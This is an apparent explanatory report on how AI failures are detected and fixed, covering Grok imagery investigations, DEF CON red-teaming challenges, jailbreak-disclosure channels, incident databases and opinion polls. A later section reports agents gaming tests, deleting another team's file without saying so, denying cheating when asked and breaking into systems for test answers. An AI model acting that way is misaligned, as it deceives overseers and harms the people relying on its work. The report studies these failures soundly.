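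Pressure grew after the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation, which can end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

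The European Commission also opened an investigation on 26 January, and on 3 February Britain's data protection regulator began examining whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully. The same day, Ofcom explained why it was not investigating how the separate Grok app created such images. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. Apart from a duty to keep children away from pornography, it mostly does not cover what a chatbot produces for one person in a private chat. Ofcom could therefore have power over an image shared on X but little over the same image created in the app.

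The legal process took much longer than X's response. Ofcom had warned that such investigations typically take months, and it was still issuing updates on this one in October.

Public posting made the failure easy to detect and helped researchers measure it, but it also caused much of the harm, because each image could humiliate the person in it in front of friends, colleagues and strangers. If a user had made an image and kept it private, the person in it might never have known.

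### Why some repairs took longer

| Failure | How visible it was | Who noticed | Time to a first fix | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing's hostility | Only in long chats, until users published them | A user in India, then preview users and journalists | 86 days from the forum complaint, 10 from the preview's launch | Shorter chats, with limits that Microsoft later relaxed |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | In everyday chats, with many screenshots | Users, after testers had felt uneasy | About 2 days to a new system prompt, 4 to a full rollback | Sycophancy tests before release |
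| Delusions and self-harm | Hidden in private chats, often for weeks | Relatives, journalists and clinicians | Months | Retrained models and wider mental health tests |
| Grok's sexualised images | Posted in public | Other X users, researchers and a charity | About 3 weeks | Restrictions on Grok's X account |

Visibility explains much, but not all, of the difference in speed. OpenAI undid the April update quickly by switching everyone back to the previous version. But it had no earlier model known to handle delusions well, so it first had to decide, with clinicians' help, what a good answer would be. X's problem was technically simpler because the company needed no new research to decide that Grok should not undress strangers, and it could restrict what the Grok account would do with photographs of people.

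The times in the table also depend on where the count starts. Microsoft was quick if the count starts with the worldwide preview, but slow if it starts with Gupta's complaint. The count for delusions has no clear starting point because nobody knows when the first harmful conversation happened.

The most serious of these harms took the longest to fix. A flattering answer about a silly business plan did most users no harm, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. People in a mental health crisis had more at stake, but they were less able to recognise the failure, and nobody was with them to see the screen. Developers who judge urgency by the number of complaints will tend to fix the less serious failures first.

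All four failures became widely known, so they are a poor sample for judging how well public exposure works in general. Gupta's complaint would probably have stayed unnoticed among old forum posts if the new Bing had been polite in February. A similar complaint that never reached a journalist would be missing from this comparison.

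## What do public red-teaming events and flaw reports add?

Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney reached a representative who did not know what it was about. Organizers of public red-teaming events try to avoid that outcome by inviting outsiders to look for failures and having judges ready to examine what they find. The first large event of this kind took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas.

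### The 2023 challenge

AI Village, which hosts AI events at DEF CON, ran the Generative Red Team Challenge with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies took part only because the White House got involved, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

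Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a mountain range, cite a law that does not exist or reveal a hidden credit card number. Anyone who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and judges awarded points if they agreed. The organisers' data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions. The judges accepted 2,702 of them (42%).

In 2024, Humane Intelligence published a transparency report written with staff from Google and the AI company Cohere. The chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into error, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. But although Qatar is not a significant iron producer, when a contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest affected the economy,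 a chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore".

Ordinary users can cause the same error without meaning to. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary, which points out that people are more conversational with chatbots than with search engines, and mention their preferences and personal details. A person who asks why a herbal tea cures migraines may therefore get an explanation instead of a correction. This finding was public about a year before OpenAI, one of the participating companies, released the flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy.

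The report also found that when users wrote aggressive messages, the models mostly matched their tone without making it more extreme, and in a few cases calmed the exchange. But matching a hostile user's tone can reinforce what that user already believes.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions that judges accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
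| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment from overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| Claims that some groups are worth less | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

People submitted only conversations they believed had succeeded, so these percentages show how many of the claimed successes the judges confirmed. The 76% figure does not mean that chatbots got 76% of sums wrong.

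The event's 17,469 conversations added little in volume, since the public has that many in about a second and a half at a billion conversations a day. Across eight models and 21 challenges, they average roughly 104 for each combination, with about 24 per model for overcorrection. They were also short, averaging 9.4 messages, or fewer than five questions with their answers. Such a test could easily have missed Bing's hostility, which emerged in chats of 15 or more questions.

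The participants' varied knowledge was more useful, because it exposed failures that other testers might have missed. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. CyberScoop reported that the model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but left out his part in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Andreas Haupt, a German-speaking doctoral student, found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

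Comparing the companies was impossible because the dataset did not label conversations by vendor. The systems were also unequal, since some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete products with extra filters. Agreements with the companies also restricted what the organisers could publish.

The participants were self-selected. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened on the first day, and most had come to Las Vegas for a hacking convention. SeedAI widened the group by flying in 220 students from 18 states, but the participants still did not represent chatbot users in general.

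Even the judges did not always agree on what counted as a failure. They disagreed, for example, about a model's statement that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. Some thought the statement ranked human beings by worth, while others thought it only described the profession's value to society.

### The 2024 challenge

The next year's event replaced eight anonymous models with one named model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants also received its model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and performance. A flaw now meant behaviour that significantly violated the card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people submitted 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could live up to, so flaws were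 probably easier to find than in a carefully documented product.

Judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report gave a single example of a well-known type of failure. To keep people motivated, the judges introduced payments of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced examples of one kind to collect the smaller payment, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for those.

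Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and OLMo readily did so. The first report had eight such questions, and the judges asked for 20. They then changed the model card to say that OLMo's advice does not replace a qualified professional's.

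McGregor and colleagues believe this change makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat earlier incidents in which lawyers filed invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because the change was to a document and helps only people who read it. OpenAI had warned users from ChatGPT's first day that its answers could be false, and lawyers still filed cases it had invented.

While checking the reports, staff did find a mistake in the system itself. They had connected OLMo to its safety filter with a more permissive setting than they expected. The model and the filter had separate documentation, but a user's safety depended on how the two worked together.

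Careful judging also limited what the event could find. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges working nonstop all weekend to assess reports by hand. They had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day the organisers required submissions in English. That excluded faults like those Haupt had found a year earlier. Singapore's government has since tested models in several languages. In one comparison from IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), participants took 1.09 hours to get protected information out of a model in English, but got it immediately in Khmer.

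### Possible or frequent?

OLMo's card claimed that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A tester who gets one toxic answer has not disproved this, because a 95% refusal rate allows one failure in 20. If the true rate is exactly 95%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent questions is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Four or more failures would be much stronger evidence, because a model that meets the claim would have less than a 2% chance of producing that many. This is why AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* asked for a representative dataset and warned that a company could dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant.

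The calculation is valid only if the tester did not pick the questions after seeing the answers. Someone who asks 400 questions and reports the worst 20 can make almost any model look bad. The 2024 organisers recorded every question and answer, so the judges could check for this. The choice of group is harder to check. Shea-Blymyer wondered whether a model that refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people would break the 95% promise if it still refused more than 95% of toxic questions overall.

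A well-measured flaw still does not reveal how often users will encounter it. That depends on two quantities:

failures per conversation = share of conversations with such a request × chance of failure on such a request

Suppose a model invents an answer 80% of the time when someone asks about a law that does not exist, and one conversation in 10,000 contains such a question. At a billion conversations a day, the model would invent 80,000 answers daily. Red teamers can estimate how often the model invents an answer when asked, but estimating how often people ask such questions requires records of ordinary use.

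Larger events do not remove this gap. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while acting as agents. About 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Participants were competing for $171,800 in prizes, so this rate reflects determined efforts to cause failures. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) likewise includes the lesson that red teaming is not safety benchmarking.

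For some harms, though, one example is enough to justify acting. If a model gives one person working instructions for a chemical weapon, its developer should not wait for a representative sample. Frequency matters more for harms such as false legal information, because every chatbot makes some mistakes and the developer has to decide which to fix first.

### Informal testers

Many people test chatbots without an event or a prize. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only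 four agreed to an interview.

The testers probed language models mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of concern about the harm the models could do. Some called their hobby prompt engineering or red teaming. Others preferred alchemy or spellcasting, because they tried techniques without a theory of why those techniques worked.

They shared results on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, often within hours of a new model's release. Others copied and varied the examples, much as Twitter users had with the cropping tool, and carefully credited whoever had the idea first. A few people kept collections of examples that the developers also came to use. But a public post reveals a weakness to everyone at once, including anyone who wants to exploit it before the company fixes it.

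All the interviewees said they meant no harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also deliberately studied testers who published openly. Their work is good evidence of why such people test, but it cannot show what share of all testers are benign.

### From a finding to a fix

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. Researchers can also report flaws that affect several companies to the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports since 1988. The center alerts the companies and arranges a limited period of secrecy while they prepare a fix, after which the finding can be published. AI has parts of such a system, but they do not work well together.

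Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but not the version or the app, which a developer may need to reproduce the fault. Many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, so the channels probably miss many of the flaws people find. Few channels gave guidance on sexual images of children, although possessing them, even as evidence, can be a crime.

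*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how major developers handled reports of bypassed safeguards in August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test models and would benefit from better reporting channels, so they are not neutral, but most of their account comes from published rules.

| Channel | Who can report | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
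| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Researchers the company accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity channel | Anyone | Covers only Claude Fable 5 and pays nothing |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No way to explain the method, and no promise of action |
| The safety email address of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |
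| FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form | Anyone | Still a demonstration when it opened in July |

Companies have good reason to keep a working method confidential until they fix the problem, since publishing it would help people misuse the model. But Anthropic's bounty rules also require confidentiality for problems it has already solved, unless it consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. This secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how many serious findings the companies receive and how quickly they act. Keeping findings secret for a limited period, as in ordinary software security, would protect users and still let outsiders see the record later.

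Google objects to programmes for disclosing safeguard bypasses because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. They also suspect that companies stay silent for legal reasons, since a written report could later help prove that a company knew of a danger. Outside pressure seems to influence companies' decisions. Anthropic opened its cybersecurity channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged bypass.

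Researchers also face legal risks, since probing for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use. In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a remedy, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises its three parts. Reporters would use a standard form and follow rules such as not harming users. Companies would promise not to sue them or ban their accounts for good-faith research. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected developer and publish what the developers did about it.

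FLARE-AI puts the first part and some of the third into practice. Its form requires only six answers and lets users address one report to several companies and databases. When FLARE-AI was released, reports reached only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its creators have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the form cannot make a company respond.

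### Incident databases

A failure that has already caused harm may end up in a public database. By the end of July 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 entries in three months, compared with 108 in the three months to January, as reported in Atherton's earlier roundup. Only 11 of the 148 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or personal relationships. The largest group, with 27 entries, was scams and impersonation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that listed about 17,629 incidents and potential dangers in September.

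The two totals differ so much because the databases define and collect incidents differently. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that both databases, and a third called AIAAIC, draw on news reports. A failure that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from all three. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents the database includes. Its batch for May to July contained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched local news for older cases. The cluster preserved a record of incidents that the international press had mostly ignored, but it does not show that Kosovo had an unusual number of incidents.

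A rising total is therefore hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that an incident count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The number of people using generative AI grew much faster over those years, so the rise alone cannot show whether each use became riskier. If use doubles and the share of incidents recorded rises by half, the count triples even though the technology is no more dangerous.

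Entries also vary enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their software estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six described individual people and three were safety tests, so nearly all of that estimate must come from the other three, which combined many cases. One of those three drew on OpenAI's statement about its users.

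Slow harms are the least likely to be reported. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces an event that someone can report. Every account in the study came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

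## Which failures and risks do users not see?

People can report only the failures they notice, and they mostly notice what appears on their screen. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) surveyed 960 American adults in August 2025 about what can go wrong with AI and what harm could follow.

The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The scenarios covered 12 failure modes, and many came from real incidents. In one scenario, a cook asks for nut-free recipes and gets one that includes a cereal containing nuts. Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only what the user wanted from Waso and suggested what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong and described a possible consequence.

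### Failures on the screen and behind it

When participants had to suggest a failure, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor output, such as wordy or robotic text, and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. When they explained their opinion of AI's capabilities earlier in the survey, the figures were 10.5% and 15.3%. In response to both questions, few people mentioned malicious use, developers collecting data without consent, unclear information about a model's limits, or uses that developers had not foreseen.

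Li and colleagues conclude that people are widely aware of errors in a chatbot's output but often unaware of failures caused by its design or data. These percentages only weakly support that conclusion, because the questions were open-ended. Someone planning a trivia night may know that developers collect personal data but see no reason to mention it. Most scenarios also asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which made them less likely to think of malicious use.

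Comparing the two halves of the sample is more informative. The table below gives the consequence that people named most often in four of the scenarios, with the number who named it in brackets. Each group had about 20 people.

| Use of the chatbot | Consequence named by people who read only this | What went wrong | Consequence named by people who read both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice about a property line | Legal trouble (14) | Waso cited a law that does not exist | Legal trouble (17) |
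| Finding fun places nearby | Lost time (8) | Waso gave out a real person's name, email address and phone number | Disclosure of personal information (10) |
| Proofreading an article about a female chief executive | Trouble at work (7) | Waso changed her pronouns to male ones | Stereotyping (6) |
| Writing short stories in class | Loss of creativity or critical thinking (10) | Students used Waso to write conspiracy theories | Spread of false beliefs (7) |

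People foresaw the legal trouble without help, but in the groups that read only the request, fewer than one in five thought of disclosure or stereotyping. Once participants read what Waso had done, these became the most common answers. The groups are too small for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests people can recognise such harms and do not think of them while using a chatbot. One concrete example may be enough to bring them to mind.

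News reports can supply such examples. In the survey, 11.6% of people who explained their opinion of AI's impact mentioned environmental damage, which users can't see in a conversation with a chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned of it from the media. Non-users raised data collection more often than users did, and one described AI as "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". But there were only 63 non-users, and some may avoid AI because they already object to how companies build it.

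The participants knew AI unusually well. Almost all of them (93%) used at least one AI tool, probably because the recruitment notice mentioned AI, and more than half of these users considered themselves proficient. A lack of practice therefore does not explain the blind spots.

### Answers that users cannot check

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read chatbots' answers to test questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the longer versions were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how certain the model was, participants' estimates improved.

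People do not believe everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Judging advice by its reasons is sensible with a human adviser, who will usually struggle to defend a made-up claim. It works less well with a language model, which can write a fluent justification for a false answer as easily as for a true one. Checking the facts independently would be safer, but it takes effort. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people frequently followed incorrect recommendations when checking them was hard work, and explanations did not consistently help.

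More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake, because people check some answers and not others. Suppose someone asks 100 questions and checks only the 20 easiest to verify, such as the opening times of shops. One answer is wrong, so the chatbot seems to be 95% accurate. If 20 of the 80 harder answers are also wrong, its real accuracy is:

(19 + 60) / 100 = 79%

Another hundred questions of the same kind would only make this person more confident in the 95%. One participant in Li and colleagues' survey called AI "non biased and fact based", which may have accurately described every answer the participant had checked.

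### Changes too slow for a single chat

Users cannot detect some harms from any single answer. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. One mention may mean little, but a trend over many conversations can indicate serious risk. A safety test that examines each conversation separately could pass them all and miss the trend. It could also miss growing loneliness, changing beliefs and declining skills. People who rely on satellite navigation, for instance, can become worse at finding their own way.

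A small weekly change is hard to notice even when the total is large. If a translator who leaves the first draft to a chatbot loses 0.5% of some skill each week, the share remaining after a year is:

0.995⁵² ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the skill is gone, but no week felt different from the one before. X-ray operators' cancers were similarly slow to appear. The AI's help can also hide the loss, because the finished work stays good. Suh and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists in which immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual decline in expertise and independent judgement. The specialists would discover the decline only when they had to work without the AI.

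Researchers can look for slow effects by following the same people over time. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, a feature that Google and its competitors are all adding to their chatbots. Another group's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to people. The researchers also found that seeking advice from AI can affect people's willingness to seek it from other humans.

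All three groups used a chatbot, so the experiment tests the effect of personalisation much better than the effect of using one. Answers might have changed over the five days partly because people had become used to the questions. Five days is also very short compared with the years many people have used ChatGPT.

Suh and colleagues covered a longer period by following up with people from a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Some participants in that experiment had to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. They became more attached to the chatbot, but neither they nor the comparison group reported becoming more dependent on AI. A year later, 114 of the original 149 participants answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and interferes with the rest of their life.

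Most had no such problem. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The five weeks of assigned use left no detectable difference between the groups. However, people who said in 2024 that they used AI at least partly for escape or company scored about half a point higher than the rest. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problems, compared with 22% for frequency of use.

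These results are reassuring about the average user, but they may miss those most at risk. Of the 35 people who did not return, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. The researchers measured problematic use only once, so they cannot show that it grew. They measured emotional use in the same survey, and people may turn to AI for comfort because they already have a problem. People can report only what they have noticed about themselves, so a questionnaire is better for studying compulsive use than a gradual loss of judgement.

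### Work that only looks finished

An agent can hide a failure much faster because the user often sees only the end result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, compares 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, and an agent that fools the scoring system can earn the same reward as one that does the job.

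*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The person who gave the order would have seen free space and a completed task.

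Rates varied greatly between models. The figures for Claude and Grok in the table below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
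| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Even a low rate matters to someone who delegates a lot of work, because an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 15% chance of cheating at least once over 20 tasks like those in the test. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these rates do not measure how often users are affected.

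Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating can also have consequences beyond the task. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

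Users do notice some misbehaviour by agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from public posts, mostly on sites that programmers use. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several. The largest category, at 43.4% of reports, is overeagerness, such as an agent rewriting code that nobody asked it to change. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of reports. Only 1.2% describe tampering with tests, and 0.4% describe backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

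Nobody has verified these reports, and they cannot show how common each behaviour is. Users are more likely to notice deleted files than a rigged test, because the rigged test passes. The low figures for tampering and backdoors could mean that agents seldom do these things or that users seldom find out. Gray Swan can tell which is true in its own scenarios because it records each step the agent takes. A user would have to read the agent's log or check the work by hand, and people usually use agents to avoid that work.

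### Models the public cannot use

Attentive users could in principle uncover any of these failures in a product they have access to, but they cannot examine a model that a company has not released. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are not affected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

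People who used the companies' public chatbots had no way of learning this. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, which protects systems that have not yet switched. But they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long the models had this ability before the public heard of it.

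The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A user who asks for such an attack should get a refusal, which won't show whether the model could have developed one. Good safeguards therefore make a model's dangerous abilities harder for the public to observe.

Most people form their opinion of AI from a free or cheap product, which can mislead them about the most capable systems. Someone whose free chatbot miscounts the guests on a wedding list may find it absurd that AI could threaten encryption. After reading about the cryptography findings, the same person might just as easily assume that the free chatbot is brilliant too, and trust what it writes about a drug dose.

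Users can also overestimate or underestimate AI's safety. A weak model's mistakes are often obvious and do little damage, which can make AI seem clumsy but harmless. A stronger agent with access to a company's files can do more damage and may be better at hiding it. Someone whose agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, could conclude that all agents cheat constantly, although GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's test. Users can learn little about the next model from the one they have, because models don't become steadily safer or more dangerous as they improve. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding deception in its own tests, yet the next Astra model had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models that Gray Swan compared.

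### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders can now examine some of what the public cannot see. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

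METR is also one of four embedded assessors that OpenAI admitted in November, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Evaluators with internal access can check whether a company describes its tests accurately. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers and answer to a regulator, these evaluators have access because the companies invited them.

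The limits on publication are harder to judge. The cryptography findings show that companies need some power to redact, but readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. Delays are also a problem, because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people are using it. Evaluators could reduce both problems by stating in each report how much the company removed, why, and how long it asked them to wait.

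## Do people who use AI worry about it more or less?

Most people form their opinion of AI from using it and from what they hear about it, and few will ever read an outside evaluator's report. Using AI seems to make people less worried, while hearing about it seems to make them more worried. People who use chatbots tend to worry less than people who don't, and experiments suggest that use itself is part of the reason. But Americans overall are more worried than they were before ChatGPT, and worry is still rising among young adults, the age group most likely to use chatbots.

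### How concern has changed

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
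| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between Pew's December 2022 survey, taken about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and its survey the following summer. The national total has barely changed since then, but between 2023 and 2026 concern fell by 12 percentage points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 points among those under 30. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in June 2026.

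Young adults are the most likely to use a chatbot at all, but they do not stand out for daily use. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of adults under 30 use one daily, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49. Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effects over the next 20 years, with 48% expecting it to be bad for society and 37% for them personally.

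*Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. The 2026 figure comes from interviews with 3,270 adults for Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The Gallup and Pew surveys therefore show different trends in national opinion, but both show that young adults have become much more negative.

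Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, found that the share of the public who thought AI would be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in the autumn of 2025 to 70% in April 2026. In Pew's February survey, only 16% expected a positive effect on society over 20 years. Another 31% expected equal good and harm, and 13% were unsure. Even if all of these people had chosen "positive", the total would have been only 60%, so the middle option alone can't explain the gap between the polls. Pew's longer horizon or differences between the samples probably matter too. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a person can expect a net benefit and still be more concerned than excited.

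Americans are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all 25 countries. ChatGPT spread quickly in South Korea too, so people in a country can adopt AI fast without becoming as worried as Americans.

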